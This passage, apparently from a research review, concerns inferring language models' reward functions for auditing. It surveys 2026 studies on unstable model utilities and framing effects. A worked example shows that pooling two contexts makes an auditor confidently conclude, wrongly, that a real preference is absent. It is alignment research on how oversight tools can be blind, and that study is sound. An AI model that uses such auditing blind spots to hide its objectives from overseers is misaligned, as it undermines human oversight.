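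Hahami and colleagues nevertheless suggest a Bayesian last layer as an alternative to ensembles, because its Gaussian posterior takes little computation. *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compared uncertainty methods for reward models and found that the best method varied from case to case.

### Whether one reward is enough

Some reward explains any change between two models perfectly, provided the baseline could have produced everything the trained model writes. Rearranging the formula for the trained policy gives this reward as $c \log(\pi_E/\pi_B)$, a function of prompts and completions. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's point that some planner makes every reward fit. The substantive assumption is that a *simple* reward fits and stays the same across contexts.

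The evidence is mixed on whether language models have stable utilities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Mazeika and colleagues, who fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models and found them coherent, even when the wording or language changed. Trhlik and colleagues instead varied the task around each choice, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, the broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in two regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

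Wording can matter even more. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models picked one option 4.3% of the time under one description of a group vote and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that no single utility function reproduced six models' judgements of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Those judgements concern someone else's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about a model's own objective.

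Even coherent choices may not reveal what drives a model's behaviour in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models a reward for good work, which was an outcome the models had strongly preferred when asked. The models did no better than when they were offered an outcome they disliked, or nothing. The Alignment Auditor infers a reward function from what a model writes, not from its stated preferences. But its tests all use the same kind of prompt, so they don't show that the inferred reward function predicts behaviour in a different task.

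A posterior over a single reward can hide this problem. Suppose a model strongly prefers formal wording in news articles and informal wording in Reddit posts, and an auditor collects 500 pairs from each. Every pair differs by one unit of formality, the prior variance is 1 and $\alpha = 1$. The two sets of evidence cancel, so the weight on formality has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.06. The auditor would confidently conclude that formality doesn't affect the model's preferences. The auditor's predictions would still look calibrated, because they would give the more formal text a 50% chance of being preferred in every pair, and the model would prefer it in half of them.

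Fitting the two contexts separately gives weights of about +4.7 and −4.7. An auditor who doesn't know which contexts matter could use a model like Choi and Kim's, which groups demonstrations by reward and keeps some probability for a new reward. A simpler check is to infer the reward from news articles and see whether it predicts the Reddit posts.
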